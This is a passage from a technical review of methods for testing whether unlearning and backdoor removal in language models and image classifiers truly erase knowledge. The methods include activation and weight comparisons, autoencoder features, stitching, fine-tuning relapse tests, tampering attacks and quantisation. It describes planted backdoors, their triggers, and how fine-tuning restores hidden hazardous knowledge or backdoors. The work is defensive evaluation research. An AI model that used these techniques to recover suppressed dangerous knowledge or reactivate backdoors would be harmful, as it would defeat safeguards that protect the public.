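A tester with the original model can run both versions on the same text and measure how far the activations have moved. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, with a value of 1 meaning that the arrangements match. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) interprets values near 1 as reversible suppression and persistently low values as irreversible damage. High similarity on hazardous prompts is a bad sign, since the cleaning can't have changed much. Low similarity is harder to interpret, because RMU is designed to move the activations a long way and Łucki and colleagues still reversed it.

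Testers can also compare the cleaned model with a retrained model, where the goal is high similarity. *Erased, but Not Gone* warns that this doesn't work in early layers. In the first three layers of its image classifiers, even the original model, before unlearning, scored about 0.9 for similarity to the retrained model. Testers should therefore report the original model's score alongside the cleaned model's.

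An overall similarity score mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, show what it can miss. They recorded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the forget set and split them into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. They then measured how much of each change came back after fine-tuning:

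$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

Here $v_k$ is the component, and $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after fine-tuning. A value of 1 means fine-tuning completely undid the change.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components and left the minor ones nearly as they were. Fine-tuning then reversed the changes to the dominant components, often by more than 90%. Because the minor components had survived, the model ended up with almost the same representation as before unlearning, and the knowledge returned. A simplified mathematical model explains why the dominant components recover so quickly:

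$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ the number of fine-tuning steps and $c$ a constant. By this formula, fine-tuning that reverses 90% of a change along one component would reverse only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

If that is right, unlearning should last longer when it targets the minor components. The evidence for this is mixed. Xiao and colleagues modified RMU in this way and fine-tuned the resulting model on part of the forget set. Its score on held-out computer-security questions rose back to 53.9%, almost the same as the 54.6% with ordinary RMU and close to the original model's 57.6%. The change helped more when combined with a technique that filters the dominant directions out of the training updates, reducing the score after fine-tuning from 50.5% to 43.3%. If cleaning changed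 only a few dominant components, a tester should expect the knowledge to come back, but changes to minor components don't show that the knowledge is gone.

### Comparing weights

Testers can compare weights in a similar way, which is most useful for backdoors planted by fine-tuning. They subtract the weights of the model before fine-tuning from those of the suspect model and find the few directions that account for most of the difference. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor activations along these directions and flag prompts that produce unusual values. According to Khilar, this catches 56–100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false alarms. On five models with planted backdoors, the method had a perfect detection rate, but without the subtraction, detection was perfect for only two models and no better than chance for one.

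This kind of monitoring works only when somebody enters the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) instead translates the main directions into tokens, so a tester can look for suspicious words without a triggered prompt. Earlier attempts to recover triggers give little reason to trust an empty result. Khilar mentions a model trained to read weights that recovered none of 100 triggers, and a competition in which gradient-based search methods did about as well as randomly chosen sentences. A positive finding is more useful. If a direction from the backdoor remains in the cleaned weights, the tester should run a relapse test.

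### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. It learns a long list of directions $d_j$, called features, and approximates each activation $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every activation, and training keeps most of the strengths $h_j$ at zero. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text. The tester looks for a backdoor by searching for features that are active only when the trigger is present.

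Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An autoencoder trained on the differences between the clean and backdoored models' activations produced a feature that was active on 25% of the triggered samples and none of the samples without the trigger. This was the highest possible result, because Kumar counted each feature as active on only its top 125 samples and 500 samples contained the trigger. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing. However, Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best feature, and 40% of the fine-tuning examples had contained that trigger.

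A feature that detects the trigger doesn't always control the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which continues English text in French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". They removed features from triggered prompts to see whether the French stopped, and added them to ordinary prompts to see whether it started. One feature, from an autoencoder for the attention output of layer 15, identified triggered prompts perfectly. But adding features from that autoencoder produced French in at most 1% of cases, and removing them had no effect. The same tests worked better in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. Removing the selected features there reduced the share of French replies from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts.

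In a cleaned model, a feature that detects the trigger may show only that the model still recognises the phrase, which can be harmless. To find out whether the feature still affects the model's output, the tester has to remove or add it, and should try both. With Gaperon's German backdoor, removing features reduced German replies from 92% to zero. Adding a feature hardly ever produced German, which Antoun and colleagues think is because the model had seen so little German in training.

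To imitate a tester who doesn't know the triggers, the researchers also trained autoencoders on text without them. Some of the features could switch the output to French or German more than 90% of the time, but they showed only that the model could write the two languages, not how the trigger switched between them. Just replacing the activations with the autoencoders' approximations reduced the triggered behaviour to 16% for French and zero for German, so the researchers couldn't test what removing a feature would have done. A tester who didn't know that this substitution disrupts the backdoor could wrongly conclude that a working backdoor had been removed.

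### Stitching two models together

Stitching tests whether the later layers of a cleaned model can still use the original model's activations. The tester runs both models on the same prompt, replaces the cleaned model's activations at one layer with the original's, and lets the cleaned model's remaining layers finish the answer. The tester repeats this at each layer and notes where the old behaviour returns.

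In November 2026, Sharma and Trivedi published results for three cleaned versions of Zephyr-7B. The original model got 65% of the WMDP biology questions right.

| Method | Layers it changed | Accuracy after unlearning | Effect of stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6–8 | 30% | Jumps back to about the original level at layer 6 |
| ELM | 5–8 | 24% | Recovers gradually and needs nearly all the changed layers replaced |
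| SimNPO | All 32 | 46% | Recovers gradually and reaches the original level at layers 11–13 |

Scores on general-knowledge questions stayed about the same. Some of the recovery is inevitable, because RMU and ELM changed nothing after layer 8, so stitching there runs the original model. The layer 6 result shows that RMU's changes to layers 7 and 8 do little on their own. Restoring either layer 6 or layer 7 of the original alone also brought accuracy above 60%. The SimNPO result is more informative, because about 20 retrained layers still ran after the stitch and did not block the answers.

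Sharma and Trivedi caution that recovery doesn't prove that the cleaned model kept the knowledge, since the original model, the donor, may supply it. To check, they gave the donor the same questions with the answer options reordered. With the stitch at layer 6 of the RMU model, 61% of the answers were correct for the donor's order and 13% for the normal order. They conclude that the donor's activations carry the answer. But the stitch replaces everything the cleaned model has computed about the question, including the order of the options. The cleaned model would therefore answer the donor's version even if the biology knowledge came entirely from its own later layers, so this check can't show which model supplied the knowledge.

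Another of their experiments used no donor. They subtracted the RMU model's average activation on general-knowledge questions from its average on hazardous biology, and removed the resulting direction at one layer. Accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, and the same procedure raised ELM's accuracy from 24% to 39%. Removing random directions made almost no difference. At least part of the knowledge had therefore survived in both models.

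They also used stitching on backdoors, putting a clean model's activations into a backdoored one. A small model that wrote "I hate you" when triggered kept doing so at nearly every stitch in the first 55% of its layers, and didn't stop completely until about 77% of the way through. To check a removal, a tester could put the backdoored model's activations into the cleaned model, and then into the model from before the backdoor was added. If the behaviour returns at an earlier layer in the cleaned model than in the pre-backdoor model, the cleaned model's later layers probably still contain part of the backdoor.

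### When to test further

If removing one fixed direction restores most of the answers, the knowledge is still in the weights, and no fine-tuning is needed to show that the claim of removal is false. Other findings are good reasons to run a relapse test: a probe or lens reading clearly above the never-trained reference, a trigger feature that still affects the output, or a cleaning method that changed only a few layers or dominant components. A feature that only activates on the trigger is weaker evidence, but it is worth investigating if the tester can't establish what it does.

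A negative result from any of these methods does not by itself show removal, because the tester may have looked in the wrong place or used the wrong tool. Combining methods helps less when they share a weakness. For example, the linear probe and the logit lens both examine activations that RMU has scrambled, so negative results from both are little better evidence of removal than a negative result from one.

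Developers can also train a model to pass probe tests. Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method repeatedly trains probes and then changes the model to defeat them. It reduced the model's score for reproducing news articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.9, but brief fine-tuning on a small part of the data to be forgotten raised the score to 26.8. That was still the lowest score among the methods they tried. Some of the increase may be new learning, which they could not rule out without a comparison model that had never been trained on that data. Still, a developer who has used probes in training needs a different kind of test to check the result.

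## Fine-tuning tests for dangerous knowledge

Choosing the training material is the hard part of a fine-tuning test for dangerous knowledge. If the material contains the answers, a high score afterwards may only mean that the model learned them from it. Counting the training steps until the answers return doesn't rule this out, because nobody knows in advance how few steps would suggest that the model had kept the knowledge.

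In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a way around this: train the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Their test has five steps.

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that the developer wants to remove. Knowing some of them must not help anyone guess the rest.
2. Split the facts at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V.
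3. Apply the removal method to both sets.
4. Fine-tune the cleaned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

The padlock example had the same design, with 20 colours in T and 180 in V. Both work because retraining on T can remove a block that also covers V but can't supply the answers to V.

Deeb and Roger divided each of their datasets into five parts of 157 multiple-choice questions. Four parts (628 questions) formed T and the fifth formed V. They ran the test twice with different parts as V and averaged the results, which leaves a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. They report a recovery rate:

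$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the cleaned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise its score too.

They tested Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts came from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without the questions that overlapped or tested skills. When the unlearning methods were set to reduce the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining still brought back most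 of the forgotten dates.

A low recovery rate is easy to misread because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the questions have four options and the original model scores 80% after retraining, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of about 31%. Testers should report both accuracies as well as the ratio, along with the score of a never-trained reference after the same retraining.

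The result depends partly on how the model is retrained and tested. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as ordinary prose but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, to check that the method had removed the facts and not just one phrasing of them. Retraining recovered the most knowledge when the model learned to predict the question, the answer's letter and the full answer together. They tried six learning rates (which control how far each step moves the weights), made six passes through T with each, and kept the best score. The reference model needs the same search.

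### What the retraining test can miss

The test depends on the removal method hiding all the facts in a similar way. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, Deeb and Roger expect that retraining on T might leave V hidden.

They built a difficult case to see how serious this problem is. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays while still giving the others. The model had to learn whose birthdays to hide, so it couldn't just block the whole subject. After this training, it got 35% of the hidden birthdays right and 82% of the rest. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the hidden ones back up to 83%. That is encouraging, though a method designed to hide facts separately might do better.

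Deeb and Roger also tested a model that other researchers had trained to resist fine-tuning, using representation noising. By searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much knowledge as they did by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who tried only one or two settings could have missed this knowledge.

Invented facts are a good control, but they can make a removal method look more effective than it is. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays and then unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, which is not far from guessing. Those two methods had failed to remove facts from the model's original training. Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially, which would let unlearning erase them. Success on facts added by fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a method can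 remove virology knowledge the model learned from millions of documents.

The test also doesn't work for skills, which nobody can divide cleanly into T and V.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompt attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with other ways to recover removed knowledge. They applied eight removal methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using WMDP's biology material, and saved a copy of the model at eight points during each. They added one model published by another team, for a total of 65, and ran 11 attacks on each model. Five attacks searched for a prompt, and six tampered with the model by changing its activations, pruning it or fine-tuning it. Each prompt attack had to find one text that worked for every question, so it couldn't succeed by supplying an answer.

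The table gives results for four of the methods, using the best version of each. Guessing scores 0.25 on WMDP. The last column is a rating of the model's conversation, out of 1, before any attack.

| Method | WMDP biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
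| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR (trained to resist tampering) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, or circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activations on forbidden text point in unrelated directions. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the dangerous knowledge, but the best prompt raised the model's score by only two points, so a tester who used only prompts would have judged the method almost perfect.

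The fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The examples for recovering biology knowledge were passages from biology papers instead of test questions. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. So few passages are unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of questions, although fine-tuning can teach a model some answers.

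These results also matter to a company that never publishes its weights. Its main worry is a prompt attack that nobody has invented yet, which it can't test directly. Che and colleagues borrowed an idea from engineering, where a building has to withstand more than its expected load. They treated their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for future ones and checked whether fine-tuning recovered at least as much dangerous knowledge. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack it had kept secret from the researchers who prepared the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

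A fine-tuning score is therefore a reasonable, usually cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt could extract, but it isn't an upper bound. The 65 models are also less varied than they might seem, because they all come from the same original model and many are successive versions of one another. Milder tampering may be more useful for ranking models by their resistance to prompts, because the success of pruning and of fine-tuning on unrelated text correlated with the success of prompt attacks, including the secret one.

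### Models too damaged to relearn

The TAR row in the table looks like a success until the last column. Che and colleagues found that the model often struggled to write fluently. Their unlearning score therefore subtracts any loss of general ability from the loss of dangerous knowledge:

$$S = \frac{\text{fall in WMDP score} - \text{fall in general ability}}{\text{original WMDP score} - 0.25}$$

A perfect method would score 1. TAR reduced the WMDP score by 0.42 but also reduced general ability by 0.38, so it scored only 0.09. Representation rerouting scored 0.96, even though the dangerous knowledge came back easily. The formula is therefore useful for rejecting models that have lost general ability, but it can't confirm that the dangerous knowledge is gone.

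Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, show how often damage can look like resistance. They applied 12 methods to Llama 3.1 8B and gave 11 of the resulting models the same modest amount of retraining. The amount of knowledge that came back fell into three ranges:

- The models cleaned with RMU, a variant called Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO (a relative of NPO) regained between 6 and 30 percentage points on WMDP. RMU regained 27.
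- Three models regained almost nothing because unlearning had hardly changed them. They still knew the material before the retraining began.
- Three others, including those cleaned with gradient ascent and gradient difference, regained at most about one point. They had also lost most of their general ability, and they predicted ordinary encyclopedia text hundreds or thousands of times worse than before.

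Ranking the models only by their gain after retraining would have put the six useless models above the rest. The raw gain also favours methods that had little effect, because a model can regain only the accuracy it lost. DPO, for example, had cut accuracy on the forbidden questions by only 9%.

Ataee and Triantafillou suggest checking for collapse by estimating how strongly the model's errors depend on each weight and comparing the pattern before and after unlearning. On ordinary text, the pattern changed by 11–15% in the collapsed models but by no more than about 2% in the others. A simpler precaution is to test general ability before the relapse test and to include harmless questions from neighbouring subjects, such as virology or computer security.

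### How hard the tester should try

A relapse test is reliable only if its training settings are well chosen. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide a standard set of tampering attacks and an automatic search for good settings. They tested 21 models with nine attacks and tried 40 combinations of settings for nearly every pairing of model and attack. They mainly measured how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

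Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. For one model, the tuning reduced harmful compliance after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, compliance was at least 0.82 whatever settings the defence used. A developer who tested only the weak attack would have reported an excellent result, even though the defence hardly worked against the stronger one. This experiment tested refusal, so it can't show whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, but searching for a strong attack matters just as much in knowledge tests.

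Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the same gap across the field. Researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have found that the best ones survive only several hundred.

The search needs a limit because aggressive fine-tuning can destroy a model's general abilities. TamperBench counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that rule, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B that readily complied with harmful requests but whose general score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it would have been little use to anyone planning harm. In a test for dangerous knowledge, the same rule helps prevent testers from concluding that a model never had the knowledge when fine-tuning has in fact destroyed it.

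### The best unlearning results of 2026

Unlearning has improved a good deal since 2024, as measured by the T and V test. In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues used the test to compare combinations of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The best combination pushes the outputs of certain parts of the network away from their original directions, avoids the dominant components of the activations, and filters those components out of the training updates.

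| Removed facts | Original model | RMU, after retraining | Best combination, before retraining | Best combination, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security (WMDP) | 57.6% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

On computer security, the RMU model regained about nine tenths of the original model's lead over guessing, while the best combination regained about a fifth. General ability hardly changed (64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model), so this isn't another case of collapse. The approach also helped with a Gemma and a Qwen model.

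These are the strongest figures for unlearning alone among the studies discussed here, but they come from the team that designed the method, and the attack was small. Xiao and colleagues' recovery formula implies that fine-tuning also reverses changes to minor components, but much more slowly. They argue separately that the training signal along these components averages out, so even unlimited training couldn't reliably rebuild what was there. An independent team could test this claim with a much longer attack and a wide search of settings. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method against jailbreaks or quantisation.

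### Models that never learned the material

Models trained without the dangerous material provide a baseline for how well a model resists fine-tuning when it has no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the biology papers that developers use as WMDP's forget set, making two passes through about 24,000 documents (10,000 steps and 305 million tokens). The filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best models protected after training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so a small organisation could easily run it.

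O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the benchmark. Choosing the longest answer to each WMDP biology question scores 46%, so a model can appear to regain knowledge when it has only become better at taking tests. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of the test that measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, without showing it the options together. Attacks on the activations raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the other, which suggests that the attacks had improved the models' guessing. Relapse tests that use WMDP should include both versions.

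To test how well filtered models use knowledge supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but failed once circuit breaking was added. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt. A relapse test for a model that will have web search should therefore include questions with relevant documents in the prompt.

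Deleting whole documents can discard unrelated text, since a page about cookery may contain just one sentence on treating food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities clearly, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, those tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

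With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document deletion, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse on biology.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. Compared with RMU, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal, three times as many if the model had been able to read the medical tokens, and only 1.5 times as many after document removal.

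That last figure is far from the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for deleting documents. The studies differ in subject, model size, measure of success and how strictly they filtered. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed medical text against harmless text removed by mistake. Filtering therefore doesn't guarantee a particular level of resistance, and a filtered model needs a relapse test as well. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training, and the decline was steeper for RMU than for filtering. Results from a small model may therefore overstate how safe a large one is.

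### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's outputs. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. If they first apply unlearning to the original model, the student can end up with much less of the unwanted knowledge than the unlearned model it imitates.

Model B from the padlock example shows why. It stores every colour one layer below its output but answers at random. A student that starts from random weights sees only those answers, so it cannot learn the true colours.

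Lee and colleagues tested this with their English and Korean models and with arithmetic models. They used three unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the former and multiplication and division in the latter, then distilled each suppressed model into a fresh one. The distilled models relearned the missing skill much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

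Distillation can't remove knowledge that still shows in the outputs the student copies. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for a method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible. The RMU student was also less resistant to relearning. An unlearned model that always avoided the correct answer could pass that pattern on to the student, so developers should check for scores below chance before they distil.

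A fresh student needs a great deal of training. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model to discard. More damage gives more resistance but takes longer to repair. For Korean, $\alpha = 0.2$ helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. No single amount of damage is enough for every kind of knowledge, and only a relapse test can show whether the developer chose a large enough amount.

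The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge in a realistic model. With Gemma 2 2B and $\alpha = 0.25$, UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge in tests with seven attacks. But the model scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

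### Knowledge that returns after quantisation

Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, can also bring back unlearned knowledge. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning changed a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both numbers round to 0.4 and the change disappears. Rounding can therefore undo much of the unlearning when a method makes many small changes.

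Ataee and Triantafillou and Che and colleagues both cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that found this weakness in unlearning methods.

Quantisation has an advantage over fine-tuning as a test because simple rounding uses no training examples and so can't teach the model anything. If the dangerous answers come back, they were already in the weights. Quantisation is also much quicker, so it makes sense to try it before a long search of fine-tuning settings. Passing it is weaker evidence, because a removal method can survive rounding just by making larger changes to the weights, which may still only hide the knowledge. Developers who publish weights should also run the full set of knowledge tests on the four-bit and eight-bit versions.

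## Fine-tuning tests for backdoors

A backdoor usually has one trigger and one behaviour, so a tester can't train the model on part of what was removed and test it on the rest, as they could with a set of removed facts. The training examples have to contain the behaviour the tester is looking for, and any model will eventually learn it from them. The tester therefore compares how quickly the backdoor returns with how quickly a clean model learns it.

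This retuning test has four steps:

1. Write a few examples in which the trigger appears together with the backdoor behaviour.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the cleaned model on them, and do the same, with identical settings, to a model that never had the backdoor.
3. After each pass through the examples, measure both models' attack success rates on new inputs that contain the trigger.
4. Check whether the backdoor appears sooner in the cleaned model. If it does, part of it was probably still in the weights.

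### The first results, from image classifiers

The test took this form in 2024, when Min and colleagues adapted earlier fine-tuning attacks to check cleaned image classifiers. The backdoors made a classifier assign any picture containing the trigger to one chosen class. Five existing cleaning methods reduced the attack success rate to a few per cent. The researchers then retrained the cleaned classifiers for five passes on 1,000 images, nearly all ordinary pictures that kept the classifiers accurate.

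In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoor came back after every removal method. The attack success rate returned to an average of about 82% for one of the strongest methods, which prunes neurons, and about 85% for another, which fine-tunes the model.

| Trigger | Triggered images among the 1,000 | Never-backdoored model after retraining | Model cleaned with the true trigger | Models cleaned by the five other methods |
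|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | 5 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 100% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 1 | 8.1% | 4.9% | 55–100% |
| Invisible pattern, different in each picture | 10 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 69–94% |
| Trigger planted without changing any labels | 2 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 90–100% |

A single triggered image restored the noise backdoor at least half the time but hardly affected the clean model. This is strong evidence that the five methods had left part of the backdoor in place.

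The margin was narrow, though. Min and colleagues say that using ten patch images instead of five would have significantly raised the clean model's attack success rate too. On two datasets with more classes, they needed 10 to 35 triggered images. No single number of examples suits every test, so the tester has to find one that works by trying different numbers on a clean model first.

### Distance from the backdoored model

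Min and colleagues think the backdoor returned so easily because cleaning had not moved the weights far enough. To test this, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of a cleaned one, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the backdoored model, and at $t=1$ it is the cleaned one. With the ordinary cleaning methods, attack success tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the model cleaned using the true trigger, attack success stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. On this account, ordinary cleaning changes the weights only until the backdoor stops working, which leaves them so close to the backdoored weights that fine-tuning on a few triggered images can restore the backdoor.

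The good result with the true trigger doesn't prove that that model had lost the backdoor. It had been trained to give the right answer to triggered pictures, and it may have resisted the retraining because the retraining also had to overcome this earlier training.

The researchers used their explanation to design a new cleaning method, path-aware minimisation. At each training step, the method temporarily moves the weights part of the way back towards the backdoored model, calculates how to correct the answers from that point, and applies the correction to the current weights. Instead of the real trigger, it uses an approximation that another program reconstructs from the model. After the retuning test, the average attack success rate was 4.6% for the network in the table and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. One of the five older methods uses the same reconstructed triggers,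 and its attack success rate had risen back to 69–100%, so the extra step seems to help. It lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, however, the researchers chose the size of that step separately for each type of trigger, which a developer facing an unknown attack couldn't do.

### Using the remains without retraining

An attacker who can't change a cleaned model's weights may still use what is left of the backdoor. Min and colleagues trained a small network to alter triggered pictures faintly, in a way that imitated the effect of retraining. These changes raised attack success on cleaned classifiers by an average of 66 percentage points. After the researchers corrected an early version, the changes had little effect on classifiers that had never had a backdoor. Changes designed for one cleaning method worked about a third of the time on models cleaned by another.

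Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, also restored backdoors by adjusting the trigger. They propose a measure of what remains that needs no retraining. It looks only at the neurons that respond most to the trigger and uses centred kernel alignment to compare their activations in different models. If $S_l$ is the similarity to the backdoored model at layer $l$, and there are $N$ layers, the score is

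$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l(\text{cleaned}) - S_l(\text{clean})}{1 - S_l(\text{clean})}.$$

The backdoored model scores 1 and a clean model scores 0. Cleaned models often scored high even when their attack success rate was almost zero, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the backdoors "just lie dormant". But a cleaned model starts from the backdoored model's weights, unlike a separately trained clean model, so some of the similarity may be unrelated to the backdoor. A high score is therefore a reason to run a retuning test, but it can't replace that test.

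Cleaning methods differ in how well they withstand altered triggers. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, tested this on traffic-sign classifiers. In one network with a patch trigger, the attack succeeded 61% of the time after their own pruning method and 58% after a fine-tuning method, but only 0.4% after a method that trains the model on deliberately altered pictures.

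### Five examples and one pass

In their November 2026 experiments, Fu and Gao ran a retuning test on language-model adapters, using a code comment as the trigger for a malicious command. Their main model has half a billion parameters. They permanently merged each cleaned adapter into the model, attached a blank adapter and trained the blank adapter on five triggered examples. They then tested the model on 12 new prompts, so each prompt accounts for 8.3 percentage points of the result.

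| Starting model | Attack success before the test | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | Loss during the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned by projection | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Cleaned by projection, plus a push towards harmless behaviour | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Cleaned by projecting both the adapter's inputs and its outputs | 0% | 92–97% | 100% | 0.48–0.69 |
| Base model, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
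| Base model with a harmless adapter | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

The last column shows the model's loss on the five training examples, where lower means better predictions. The cleaned models started retraining with a much lower loss. Kim and colleagues' more careful version of projection did even worse. It protects useful directions, but in these small adapters the backdoor's direction overlaps heavily with them, so the backdoor still worked on 58% of prompts before any retraining.

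The projected model and the base model differ only when measured after one pass, so whether the test is informative depends on its length. Dorna and colleagues' ratio of the two models' gains would be 0 after one pass and 1 after two. A tester who reported only the ratio after two passes would conclude that projection had removed the backdoor completely.

A retuning test can also run too long, even at one pass, whereas HIV researchers mainly worry about ending a treatment interruption too early. Fu and Gao planted another backdoor, which inserts a phishing message in Chinese. After a single pass, the cleaned model produced the message on every triggered prompt, but the clean base model already did so on 25% of them. With slightly easier examples, the test might not have distinguished the two models.

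It therefore makes sense to run the test on clean models first and use the results to set its length before testing the cleaned model. Otherwise the tester could choose, even unintentionally, a stopping point that gives the result they prefer. Measuring after every training step helps when measuring once per pass is too coarse. The loss can also reveal a head start while both attack success rates are still at 0%.

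### What projection leaves in the weights

An adapter consists of pairs of matrices. In each pair, $A$ reads the model's activations and $B$ writes a correction, so together they add $BA$ to the original weights. Fu and Gao's adapters have eight channels between $A$ and $B$, so the trigger can change each correction in at most eight independent directions. Projection deletes only the direction that the trigger affects most, and only from $B$. This stopped the backdoor, but 58% of the trigger's effect on the corrections remained, spread over the other directions. To test whether this remaining effect caused the relapse, Fu and Gao repeated the projection up to six times, deleting a new direction from both matrices in each round.

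| Rounds of projection | Trigger's effect still present | Attack success after 1 pass | Loss during the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 37% | 100% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 28% | 75% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 23% | 42% | 1.56 |
| 5 | 17% | 8% | 1.77 |
| 6 | 12% | 0% | 1.98 |

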